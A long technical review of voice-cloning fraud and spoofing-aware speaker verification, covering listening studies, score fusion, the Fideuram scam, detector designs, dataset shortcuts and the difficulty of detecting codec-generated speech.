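Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, depending on how closely the clone resembled the speaker. Familiarity therefore makes people more sensitive to errors in a clone, although participants didn't have to detect fakes.

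In other research, knowing the voice gave little protection. Gohsen and colleagues cite a test in which participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and identified the clone correctly only 37% of the time. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from that person's own number. The calls were highly persuasive, and participants thought such calls would work particularly well if the caller claimed a family emergency. With 14 participants, the experiment was too small to show how often such a call would succeed, and the familiar number may have persuaded people as much as the voice did.

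### Speaker verification against clones

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a test of three voice cloning systems against a leading speaker verification model. The model's ordinary false acceptance rate was 0.01%, but it accepted clones from all three systems at high rates. The clones' average similarity to their targets was above 0.55, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. It would therefore be hard to set a threshold that stops the clones but still accepts a customer who has a cold or a poor phone connection.

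A very low false acceptance rate is therefore no evidence that a voice login can withstand cloning, because it usually covers only human impostors.

### Combining the two scores

Spoofing-aware verification uses a verifier and a detector together to decide whether the real customer is speaking. The caller may have to pass a separate threshold for each, or the system may add the two scores, as Jung and colleagues did. In their sum, as *ELEAT-SAGA* explains, a sigmoid function first squeezes the detector's raw score s into the range from 0 to 1:

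combined score = similarity + 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Imagine five calls to a bank, all claiming to come from the same customer:

| Caller | Similarity | Raw detector score | Rescaled detector score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, clear line | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Customer, bad line | 0.62 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Stranger, own voice | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Clone A | 0.65 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
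| Clone B | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.38 |

With only the verifier and a threshold of 0.5, the bank would accept both of the customer's calls, but also both clones. Adding the detector, with a threshold of 0.5 for the rescaled score, would stop clone A, but it would also stop the customer on the bad line, and clone B would still get through. Raising the detector's threshold to 0.8 would stop clone B as well. Lowering it to 0.3 would let the customer on the bad line through, but clone B would still get through too. No detector threshold accepts both of the customer's calls and rejects both clones.

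If the bank uses the combined score with a threshold of 1.2, it makes the same decisions as with a separate threshold of 0.5 for each score. But if it lowers the combined threshold to 0.9 to accept the customer on the bad line, it also accepts the stranger. Because the two scores are added, the stranger's high score for sounding human makes up for the low score for matching the customer's voice.

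Without the rescaling, the detector's score would almost entirely determine the outcome. In this example, adding the raw scores would give the stranger 3.10 and the customer on the bad line 0.12.

Newer systems learn to combine evidence from the verifier and the detector. *ELEAT-SAGA* describes one in which a small neural network uses the internal features of both to compute a spoofing score, which is added to the voice similarity. Kurnaz, Kinnunen and Hanilçi (2025), in *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion in Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, combined the scores in two stages and added a second detector. Their equal error rate on the contest data was 1.30%, against 1.71% for the simple sum. But the contest took place in 2022, before VALL-E, so results on its fakes are weak evidence about codec language models.

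### Results on zero-shot cloning

*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) gives separate results for eight zero-shot text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. With a simple combination of the verifier's and detector's scores, the equal error rate between real customers and fakes was 3.6% to 10.6% for seven of the eight. Training the verifier and detector together lowered this to between 1.0% and 9.1%. For the remaining system, a text-to-speech model, the rate was 23.5% with the simple combination and 24.2% with joint training, a weakness that an average over all the attacks would hide.

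Contests now often use a cost instead of an error rate, because the three possible mistakes have different consequences:

cost = a · (share of customers rejected) + b · (share of other people accepted) + c · (share of fakes accepted)

The weights a, b and c reflect how common each kind of caller is and how much harm each mistake does. Organisers scale the result so that a system that makes the same decision about everyone scores 1. Researchers call this measure the a-DCF.

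Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks*, report such costs for their entry in the WildSpoof contest. Its cost was 0.0515 on the data for tracking progress and 0.2163 on the final test data, about four times as high. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes another entry, which combined several verifiers with a detector and had an average cost of 0.2017. Both systems are far better than no protection, but a bank that relied on the first system's progress result would have badly underestimated its losses.

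### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters obtained €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, and both banks declined to comment. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the story in September.

The Fideuram fraud began with a WhatsApp message to the bank's chairman, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on Corriere's reconstruction, adds that the message cited technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting itself. The amount was not unusual for such a deal at a bank that manages €450 billion.

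The chairman then received a call from someone claiming to be a senior partner he knew personally at an international law firm. The voice sounded like the partner's, and according to Reuters' sources, the callers had used AI to copy it. E-mails that seemed to come from the law firm gave details of the companies and accounts that were to receive the money. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, most of which went to China and Hong Kong.

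Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. China, Portugal and Italy worked together to recover about €53 million. Some €36 million is still missing after passing through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency. The two figures add up to €89 million, so at least one of them is probably rough. Prosecutors in Milan are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe. They are not investigating the chairman, who resigned in March for personal reasons, or any other Fideuram executive.

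The fraudsters made the request by text message, posing as the chief executive, and sent the account numbers by e-mail. They cloned the lawyer's voice for the call, so a second person seemed to confirm the request. Nobody can say whether the chairman would have paid without the call. A 2024 case in Hong Kong, which Il Post also describes, suggests that such confirmation can be decisive. An employee there was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but paid $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

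The Fideuram call deceived a person, and the reported events involved no voice authentication system. Checking the chairman's voice would not have helped, because he was the real chairman and intended to make the payment. A spoofing detector would have had to analyse the incoming call.

Neither Reuters nor Il Post names the software behind the cloned voice, so there is no basis for attributing it to a codec language model or any other kind of generator. Investigators can sometimes identify the software. In January 2024, tens of thousands of American voters received a call in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote in a primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician was paid $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million.

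### Why losses from voice cloning are hard to count

Individual cases give a sense of scale, but they are a poor basis for estimating overall losses. Large thefts are more likely to make the news than small ones, and totals of stolen money don't account for what victims recover. Reuters mentions another Italian fraud, from 2025, in which a businessman sent nearly €1 million abroad after hearing an imitation of a government minister's voice. He later got the money back.

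Official statistics can isolate voice cloning only if they record how the deception worked. A table that sorts losses by type of scheme would put the Fideuram case under "CEO fraud", where criminals pose as an executive to obtain a payment. That category would also include cases that involved only forged e-mails. A separate line for AI would still mix cloned voices with deepfake videos and machine-written messages, and someone would still have to decide how much of the €95 million to attribute to the phone call.

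Victims' reports can't establish how much fraud involves cloned voices, because people often can't tell whether a voice is synthetic. In the listening tests, listeners mistook many clones for real voices and many real voices for fakes. A count based on what victims believed would therefore miss some cloned voices and include some human impostors. Any figure for "losses to voice cloning" needs an explanation of how its compilers identified the clones.

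### Voice as one signal among several

There are strong reasons not to use voice as the only login factor. Unlike passwords, which can stay secret, people's voices are often public. Il Post points out that interviews, conferences and company videos can supply recordings of anyone prominent. Customers also can't replace a copied voice the way they can change a leaked password.

Since 2017, the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, have allowed biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a security key, partly because biometric traits are not secrets.

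It is still reasonable to keep voice as an extra check. It stops most impostors who call in their own voice, and it takes the customer almost no effort. Suppose a thief's clone passes the voice check half the time, and the thief has a one in 100 chance of also controlling the customer's security key. If these chances are independent, the thief gets past both checks one time in 200. With voice alone, half of attempts would succeed. With the key alone, one in 100 would, so adding the voice check halves the remaining risk.

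The benefit shrinks if one weakness defeats both checks. A familiar phone number, for instance, adds little because callers can fake it, as they did in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*. Staff may also be less careful once the system has approved a voice, which could leave a bank worse off than having no voice check.

If a bank locks customers out after a poor voice match, it will lock out many honest callers with bad lines. If it only runs a further check, a false alarm delays the caller by a minute or two. A good match should count for less than a poor one, because a cloned voice can produce it, and it should never be enough on its own to release money or reset an account.

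## What spoofing detectors measure

According to King, all current spoofing detectors consist of a feature extractor, which computes numbers that describe the sound (features), and a classifier, which turns the features into a score.

### One clip through a detector

Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, describe a standard detector. It takes a waveform of 16,000 samples per second, and an encoder converts this into a sequence of vectors, h₁ to h_T. If the encoder is the self-supervised speech model XLS-R, each vector covers about 20 milliseconds, so a four-second clip gives about 200 of them. The detector averages them over time:

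h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

A final layer computes one score for "real" and one for "fake" from this average, and the softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities.

Suppose a tiny clip has only four frames, with the vectors (0.2, 0.9), (0.1, 0.7), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.8). If the final layer has learned the weights 3 and 1 for "real" and 1 and 3 for "fake", the scores are

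real = 3 · 0.2 + 1 · 0.8 = 1.4

fake = 1 · 0.2 + 3 · 0.8 = 2.6

The probability that the clip is real is 1 / (1 + exp(2.6 − 1.4)), or 23%. With a threshold of 50%, the detector rejects the clip. Actual encoders produce vectors of about a thousand numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

The averaging step can hide a small edit. If a forger replaces one word that lasts 0.4 seconds, only about 20 of the 200 frames are synthetic, so they make up a tenth of the average.

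Engineers train the detector on many clips labelled "real" or "fake", adjusting its weights to make the correct labels more probable. They don't specify what counts as evidence, so the network can use any difference between the two sets of clips, even one unrelated to synthesis.

### Hand-made spectral features

Early detectors used features that engineers had designed by hand. King considers constant-Q cepstral coefficients the most important of these. Researchers devised them shortly after the first ASVspoof contest. The calculation begins by splitting the sound into frequency bands that all have the same ratio Q:

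Q = centre frequency / width of the band

An ordinary Fourier transform gives every band the same width, but with a Q of 17, a band centred on 100 Hz is about 6 Hz wide and one centred on 4,000 Hz is about 235 Hz wide. The program needs about 17 cycles of the wave to measure each band, so the narrower, low-frequency bands take longer, about 170 milliseconds at 100 Hz compared with 4 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz. The features therefore separate low frequencies finely and follow fast changes at high ones. The program takes the logarithm of the strength in each band and summarises the overall pattern in a few dozen numbers.

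Like a mel spectrogram, these features leave out phase, so they can reveal a vocoder's phase errors only when those errors also change the magnitudes. King suggests the features remain useful because engineers didn't fit them to any particular kind of fake.

### Networks that take the raw waveform

A network that works on the raw waveform can learn its own features. The reason for doing this, according to *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), is that synthesis may leave tiny irregularities from one sample to the next, which ordinary feature extraction often discards.

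Two such networks, RawNet2 and AASIST, were the baselines for ASVspoof 5, the latest contest in the series. Both take four seconds of audio, or 64,000 samples (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). RawNet2 passes the samples through 20 fixed filters and six blocks of learned ones. A recurrent network then condenses the resulting sequence into a description of the whole clip.

AASIST starts with a similar encoder, then applies graph attention. It treats regions of the spectrum and stretches of time as points in a graph, and learns how much each should influence the others. It can therefore combine slight oddities in a frequency band and at a moment in time, even if neither would be convincing alone. Many newer detectors keep AASIST as the classifier but feed it features from a self-supervised model.

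### Features from self-supervised speech models

XLS-R and WavLM learned from large collections of recordings, nearly all of human speech. Their features therefore describe human speech in detail, and Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that this should make them sensitive to small phonetic and structural oddities in a synthetic voice. The classifier that uses these features sometimes has just a few layers.

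Developers often train the encoder together with the classifier. King warns that this may raise accuracy on the kinds of fakes in the training data but make the detector worse on new kinds. A compromise is to leave most of the encoder unchanged and train a small number of added weights.

### One-class training

An ordinary classifier learns a boundary between real speech and the fakes in its training data. If real clips have features close to (0, 0) and known fakes have features close to (4, 0), a sensible boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, where the first feature is 2. A new synthesiser might produce clips at (0, 5), which are far from both groups but on the "real" side of the line, so the classifier accepts them.

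One-class training instead draws a boundary around the real speech, and the detector rejects anything outside it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 2 around (0, 0), the detector rejects the new fakes. It also rejects a genuine caller whose bad phone line puts their speech at (0, 3), so the method works only if the training data covers most of the ways real speech varies.

Many of these systems train on fakes, but only to push them out of the enclosed region, without assuming that all fakes resemble one another. According to King, a 2025 system by Ye and colleagues is the best on the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof data. It uses ordinary mel spectrograms, which suggests that the training method can matter as much as the features.

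### Audio language models as judges

An audio language model accepts sound and text together, so a user can simply ask it whether a clip is real. Its written answers are hard to score, because it might reply "fake" one time and "synthetic" the next. Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026), in *Spooftral*, instead compared the probabilities that a model called Voxtral gave to two fixed answers:

score = average log-probability of the tokens in "spoof" − average log-probability of the tokens in "bonafide"

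A simple classifier trained on the internal features of an unchanged Voxtral had an equal error rate (EER) on ASVspoof 5 of 9.75% with features from just before the language layers and 19.09% with features from after them. The language layers had learned to work with the meaning of speech, and much of the acoustic evidence became harder to separate as it passed through them. After training to detect spoofing, the EER was 4.25% for the full model and 5.08% for a version without the language layers.

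Ge and colleagues found no such advantage for Qwen2-Audio, a model with 7 billion parameters. On clips with fake speech and real background sounds, its EER was about 23%, whether it answered with a word or through an added classifier, compared with 21.2% for the standard detector with XLS-R. These rates are high mainly because of one podcast generator that was missing from the training data. A language model might be able to explain its verdict in words, but neither experiment tested whether such explanations would be correct.

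### Where in the sound the evidence lies

Ge and colleagues also removed one frequency band at a time to see how much worse each detector became. For fake speech, the detector with XLS-R depended most on the lowest band, below 800 Hz, and removing it raised the EER from 21.2% to 32.5%. A detector built on the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper depended most on the highest band, from 7,200 to 8,000 Hz, and removing it raised the EER from 23.2% to 28.4%. Many phone lines carry nothing above 4,000 Hz, so a detector that relies on the top band would lose that evidence on a call.

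Detectors with the same encoder can use different evidence. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS, on WavLM features and calculated how much each moment of a clip contributed to the score. Three researchers then listened to the most influential moments in 100 clips. For AASIST, these were often in pauses and background noise, including silences that were too clean. For CA-MHFA, they were in individual speech sounds, such as a harsh "s". For SLS, they were at word boundaries and in unusual spectra. Natural breaths counted as evidence of real speech for all three.

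To check these findings, Staněk and colleagues altered the test clips. In one test they made the pauses look like those in real speech, and in another they smoothed over the loudest speech sounds:

| Classifier | EER, unaltered | EER, pauses altered | Fakes accepted at the old threshold, pauses altered | EER, loud sounds altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06% | 5.08% | 99.99% | 17.81% |
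| CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.50% | 5.17% |
| SLS | 3.98% | 4.54% | 47.01% | 4.03% |

Staněk and colleagues describe the effect of the pauses on AASIST as catastrophic, which is true at a fixed threshold, where nearly every fake got through. But the EER increased by only one percentage point, so real and fake scores had mostly risen together. Pauses strongly affect AASIST's score, but most of its ability to tell real from fake must come from something else. The large rise in the last column suggests that loud speech sounds matter too, although Staněk and colleagues think AASIST was reacting to the smoothing itself.

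All three detectors also tended to mistake heavily compressed real speech for fake. Combining their scores lowered the EER only to 3.77%, probably because the detectors share this weakness.

### Silence as a shortcut

Waveform generators can leave regular traces, but a detector's training data may contain easier clues. In the ASVspoof 2019 data, real clips tend to have much longer silences at the start and end than fake ones. Developers usually trim silence from the recordings used to train a synthesiser, so it learns to produce speech from the very start of a clip.

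Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small network only on the length of the silence before the first word in each clip. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.1%. On the two speech synthesis tasks of ASVspoof 2021, its EERs were 19.9% and 17.4%.

Established detectors evidently relied on the same clue. When Müller and colleagues trimmed the silences from the 2019 data, RawNet2's EER rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. In another test, they trained a recurrent network on the original clips and trimmed only the test clips, and its EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

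The length of the silence may not explain the whole increase after trimming. Recorded silence contains faint room and microphone noise, which a synthesiser may imitate badly, so trimming also removes some legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues accept this and object only to the uneven lengths of the silences. A forger or an ordinary editing program can change the length of a silence without changing how synthetic the voice is.

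Such flaws also occur outside ASVspoof 2019. According to King, real and fake clips in a rival contest, ADD, differed considerably in loudness. The ASVspoof 5 organisers removed the silence at the start and end of their test clips, but the pauses within sentences remain.

### Acoustic model or vocoder?

When a detector does respond to synthesis, the evidence could come from the model that plans the sound or from the vocoder that produces the waveform. Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, separated the two in F5-TTS, which generates a mel spectrogram and passes it to a vocoder called BigVGAN. They prepared three versions of each test sentence:

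- the real recording, merely converted to another sampling rate
- the real recording's own mel spectrogram, turned back into sound by BigVGAN
- new speech, for which F5-TTS generated a spectrogram from the text and BigVGAN turned it into sound

The second and third versions share a vocoder, so a difference between them must come from the spectrogram. Shin and colleagues tested three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019: SLS and XLSR-Mamba, which use XLS-R, and AASIST-L, which takes the raw waveform. An EER near 50% is no better than guessing:

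| Collection | Version | SLS | XLSR-Mamba | AASIST-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | resampled recording | 45.3% | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| LibriSpeech | real spectrogram, BigVGAN | 38.0% | 38.6% | 50.6% |
| LibriSpeech | generated spectrogram, BigVGAN | 15.5% | 12.4% | 28.8% |
| VCTK | resampled recording | 51.3% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| VCTK | real spectrogram, BigVGAN | 45.9% | 45.3% | 51.3% |
| VCTK | generated spectrogram, BigVGAN | 3.5% | 4.4% | 29.0% |

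The detectors found little evidence of spoofing when BigVGAN was used alone. Most of the evidence appeared only when F5-TTS generated the spectrogram. That evidence may come from artefacts in the spectrogram, but the generated speech also had its own timing and intonation, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The result also depends on the vocoder. F5-TTS can also use Vocos, and when Vocos rebuilt real spectrograms, SLS had an EER of 12.0% on LibriSpeech and 22.0% on VCTK. On LibriSpeech, SLS separated real recordings rebuilt by Vocos from untouched speech more accurately than it separated complete fakes made with BigVGAN. King's view that detectors rely on traces of waveform generation fits the Vocos results much better than the BigVGAN results.

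Shin and colleagues then tested SLS on speech from an updated version of the F5-TTS acoustic model. Its EER on LibriSpeech rose from 15.5% to 19.4%, although the speech quality was about the same. To find out whether the evidence of synthesis had disappeared or only changed, they trained SLS further on about 2,600 real VCTK recordings and synthetic counterparts from the updated model. The EER on LibriSpeech fell to 7.5%, which showed that the speech still contained evidence the detector could learn to use. For the original F5-TTS, which the extra training had not included, the EER fell from 15.5% to 5.9%.

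Retraining on LibriSpeech instead lowered the EER for the updated model to 1.7%, but raised it from 2.9% to 8.4% on the telephone task of ASVspoof 2021 and from 7.5% to 10.7% on In-the-Wild. After the VCTK training, the EERs on those two tests were 3.4% and 9.5%. An operator who retrains a detector for a new generator therefore has to check that it still catches fakes from the old ones.

The experiment covers only one acoustic model, F5-TTS. That model uses no discrete tokens, so the results can't show how much evidence a codec's decoder leaves.

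### The ASVspoof contests

The ASVspoof series grew out of a conference session in 2013. Each edition made the task more realistic in some way:

| Edition | What it tested |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion, in clean recordings |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings |
| 2019 | Synthetic and replayed speech, in separate tasks, with neural synthesis for the first time |
| 2021 | Speech sent over phone networks, replay in real rooms, and deepfakes in compressed media files |
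| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Speech from about 2,000 volunteers with their own microphones, attacks designed to mislead detectors, and a neural codec |

The 2021 deepfake task included more than 100 synthesis algorithms, according to *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), but the organisers provided no new training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in a longer paper also titled *ASVspoof 2021*, report that detectors performed fairly well on compressed speech but badly on speech from collections not used in training. Earlier editions had drawn most of their real speech from VCTK, so a detector could do well by learning what VCTK sounds like.

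For ASVspoof 5, the organisers took real speech from volunteers' audiobook recordings and had outside teams clone the voices. They also added an "open" condition, in which contestants could use models pretrained on other data. The difference was large:

| System | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| RawNet2 baseline | 36.0% |
| AASIST baseline | 29.1% |
| Best entry, contest data only | 8.6% |
| Best entry, open condition | 2.6% |

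The five best open entries all used self-supervised speech models, and each combined between two and six detectors.

The organisers ranked these entries by a cost like the one for spoofing-aware verification, but without the term for human impostors:

cost = β · (share of real clips rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The organisers assumed that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a real clip. This gives β = (1/10) · (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. At its ideal threshold, the best open entry had a detection cost of 0.075. At the organisers' preset threshold of −ln 1.9, or about −0.64, its cost was 1. All its scores lay between 0 and 1, above that threshold, so it accepted every clip. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) show in a later paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, that a simple rescaling of the scores removes most of this problem.

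They also tested four of the five best open entries on older collections. The EERs were 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample of ASVspoof 5, but above 10% on every other collection, except for one result of 6.9%. Doing well in the contest was therefore weak evidence that a detector would work elsewhere.

Detection error also depends heavily on the type of synthesis. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a newer detector with an EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. Its EER for individual attacks ranges from 0.48% to 7.74%. The hardest attack to detect was YourTTS, a zero-shot cloning system that was also the hardest for the open entries.

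### Neural codecs in ASVspoof 5

EnCodec was the only neural codec that the organisers applied to the test audio; the others, such as Opus and AMR, were conventional. They used EnCodec at 1,500 to 24,000 bits per second, alone in one condition and after MP3 compression in another. Both real and fake clips went through EnCodec, and the real ones still counted as bona fide. The organisers' training data contained no coded audio, and they left EnCodec out of the speaker verification part of the contest.

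The two EnCodec conditions were the hardest for most entries. The detector in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) had an EER of 1.17% on uncoded audio and 5.02% overall, and some of its worst results were on audio compressed with MP3 and then EnCodec. Codecs affected the newer detector less. Its EER was between 2.9% and 3.5% in every coded condition except a simulated phone call, where it was 4.5%.

These conditions test whether a detector can handle recordings that have passed through one particular codec. They don't test speech from a codec language model, since none of the attacks is a system like VALL-E. Two of the attacks, ZMM-TTS and XTTS, do generate discrete tokens, but they turn the tokens into sound without a neural codec's decoder. These were the two easiest attacks for the newer detector, with EERs of 0.76% and 0.48%, so predicting tokens evidently isn't enough to make speech hard to detect.

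## Why detectors trained on older synthesis miss codec-generated speech

A detector trained on older synthesis has learned to recognise the traces that vocoders leave. In codec-generated speech, the waveform comes from a codec's decoder, which leaves different traces, so the detector may not recognise the speech as fake.

### Different decoders, different traces

A vocoder and a codec's decoder do much the same job. Each turns a slow sequence of vectors into thousands of samples per second, often with upsampling layers. A layer that doubles the rate puts a zero after every value and smooths the result with a learned filter. Liu and Liu (2026) explain in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* how this can add a faint tone. If the filter has the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the input is a constant 1, the output alternates between 0.9, the sum of the first and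 third weights, and 0.5, the sum of the second and fourth. This alternation is the tone, and it remains unless training happens to make the two sums equal.

Its frequency depends on how many values per second enter the layer:

possible peaks = 1, 2, 3, … × the layer's input rate

The voice cloning program OpenVoice produces 22,050 samples per second through layers that multiply the rate by 8, 8, 2 and 2. Its third layer receives 22,050 / (2 × 2) = 5,512.5 values per second, so a peak can appear at 5,512.5 Hz. SoundStream's decoder produces 24,000 samples per second through factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2. Its third layer receives 3,000 values per second, so peaks can appear at 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 Hz. A detector that relied on a peak at 5,512.5 Hz would not find one in SoundStream's output.

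Decoders that finish with an inverse Fourier transform can also leave peaks at frequencies that depend on the spacing of their frames. These tones come partly from the architecture, since *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) shows them in the output of untrained networks. Their strength varies, though, and a detector can use many other clues.

In *CodecFake+*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) compared the traces left by whole codecs. They passed real recordings through each codec, subtracted the original spectrogram from the rebuilt one, and measured how similar the differences were from codec to codec, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two settings of the same codec scored 0.45 on average. Codecs that differed only in the quantiser scored 0.32, about the same as different codecs that share a general design. Codecs that differed only in the decoder scored 0.22. The shape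 of the trace therefore seems to depend much more on the decoder than on the quantiser.

### Old detectors on re-synthesised recordings

Encoding and decoding a real recording with a codec is a good way to test the decoder's effect, because the words and speaker stay the same. Two teams did this in 2024 and gave their collections almost the same name. In *CodecFake*, Wu, Tseng and Lee (2024) ran VCTK recordings through 15 codec models of six designs. AASIST and its smaller version AASIST-L, both trained on ASVspoof 2019, had EERs above 30% for most codecs. ASVspoof 2019 also took its real speech from VCTK, so unfamiliar recording conditions can't explain the high error rates.

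The other collection, Codecfake, is much larger. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Codecfake Dataset and Countermeasures for the Universally Detection of Deepfake Audio*, passed 132,277 English and Chinese recordings through seven codecs, which gave 925,939 fakes. They trained four detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and then, separately, on six of the codecs, keeping DAC for testing. These are the EERs of the detector that did best on ASVspoof 2019, which feeds features from XLS-R to AASIST:

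| Test data | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Trained on six codecs |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.122% | 3.806% |
| SoundStream | 40.142% | 0.167% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 42.908% | 0.008% |
| FunCodec | 44.564% | 0.023% |
| EnCodec | 33.580% | 0.015% |
| AudioDec | 39.197% | 0.038% |
| AcademiCodec | 44.889% | 0.106% |
| DAC (not in the training data) | 45.804% | 0.884% |
| Average of the seven codecs | 41.583% | 0.177% |

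*Codecfake* (2024), a shorter paper on the same collection, reports this as a 41.406% reduction in the average EER. That figure is the drop in percentage points (41.583 − 0.177), and the relative reduction is 99.6%.

The good result on DAC depended on the detector. The other three detectors, trained on the same six codecs, had EERs of 5.2%, 15.3% and 30.9% on DAC. Codec training also made the best detector worse on the older fakes (top row of the table). When Xie and colleagues trained it on both kinds of fake, its EER was 0.625% on ASVspoof 2019 and 0.122% on the codecs.

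The codec-trained detector's EER rose with bit rate for EnCodec, from 0.008% at 3,000 bits per second to 0.650% at 24,000, presumably because finer rounding leaves the sound closer to the original. For FunCodec, it stayed at 0.015% over the same range.

### From re-synthesised to generated speech

A fraudster's clone contains words the target never said. Engineers train detectors on re-synthesised real recordings instead, mainly because many developers keep their generators private, while the codecs are usually public. The substitution makes sense because both kinds of audio go through the same last step. EnCodec's decoder produces the audio from VALL-E's tokens and from the tokens of a real recording compressed with EnCodec, so it should leave the same traces in both.

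Wu and colleagues tested this by training AASIST-L on one codec at a time and then giving it generated speech. They made the VALL-E clips with an open re-implementation and took the others from the developers' demonstration pages. The columns show the EER for four of the training sets:

| Generated speech | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | EnCodec | SpeechTokenizer | FunCodec (one version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
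| VALL-E | 755 | 13.91% | 0.40% | 0.53% | 56.29% |
| VALL-E X | 36 | 33.33% | 5.56% | 25.00% | 58.33% |
| SpeechX | 12 | 25.00% | 8.33% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

The well-known figure of 0.40% is the best of 15 results, and it came from the codec that VALL-E uses. Nine of the 15 codec-trained detectors did worse on VALL-E speech than the one trained on ASVspoof 2019. Some had EERs above 50%, which means that they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. Training on a codec is evidently no help in itself if it is the wrong codec. (With 12 clips, the SpeechX results are too uncertain to support any conclusion.)

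When trained only on ASVspoof 2019, the XLS-R detector had an EER of 33.6% on real recordings that had been through EnCodec, but 0.225% on speech from VALL-E. Codec training did not change the VALL-E figure. Most of the evidence in those clips must therefore have come from something other than the decoder, such as the timing, intonation or pauses. Shin and colleagues' experiment with F5-TTS suggested the same. A detector that fails on re-synthesised recordings may still catch complete fakes.

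However, it missed many of the fakes on demonstration pages. In a later test, Xie and colleagues collected 12 sets of audio from language models that generate sound, ten of them from such pages. The detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an average EER of 24.4%, and the one trained on Codecfake had 9.4%. They say the Codecfake detector reached 0% under most conditions, but their table shows 0% for six of the 12.

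Several of those perfect scores come from very few clips. The set for a system called RALL-E had five real clips and five fakes, and a detector that missed 45% of such fakes would still catch all five about one time in 20. The result for VALL-E 2 is stronger because the EER fell from 33.2% to 0% on a larger set of 91 fakes and 33 real clips.

Codec training cut the average equal error rate (EER) from 21.0% to 1.3%, excluding two test sets where the EER was 50% even after this training. One was piano music, which was not in the detector's training data. In the other, from a system called UniAudio, the detector labelled every genuine clip as fake.

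### Sorting codecs by design

By 2025 there were too many codecs to treat each as a separate case. *CodecFake+* extends Wu and colleagues' collection to 31 codec models from 21 families, which re-synthesised nearly 43,000 VCTK recordings for training. The test set has 931 fakes from 17 generators and 850 real clips. Of the real clips, 576 come from a collection for testing another speech generator, E2 TTS, and the rest come from developers' demonstration pages. The paper sorts codecs by three parts of their design:

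| Part | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiser | several codebooks | EnCodec, DAC |
| | one codebook | BigCodec, WavTokenizer |
| | scalar: rounds each number separately | SQ-Codec |
| Auxiliary objective (an extra goal in training) | none | EnCodec, DAC |
| | semantic: match a self-supervised model's features | SpeechTokenizer, Mimi |
| | disentanglement: keep content, speaker and other traits apart | FACodec, TiCodec |
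| Decoder | time domain: upsamples to a waveform | EnCodec, DAC |
| | frequency domain: ends with an inverse Fourier transform | Vocos, WavTokenizer |

(The vocoder Vocos here rebuilds sound from EnCodec's tokens, and the combination counts as a codec.)

Chen, Du and colleagues first trained a detector on each codec model separately. Only six of the 31 beat the 18.9% EER of a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019. They then tried several ways of combining the data:

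| Training data | EER on the 17 generators | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 18.92% | 13.89–38.64% |
| All 31 codec models, sampled at random | 50% | – |
| The three chosen as best | 14.09% | 8.65–41.41% |
| Balanced by quantiser | 21.93% | 16.62–28.01% |
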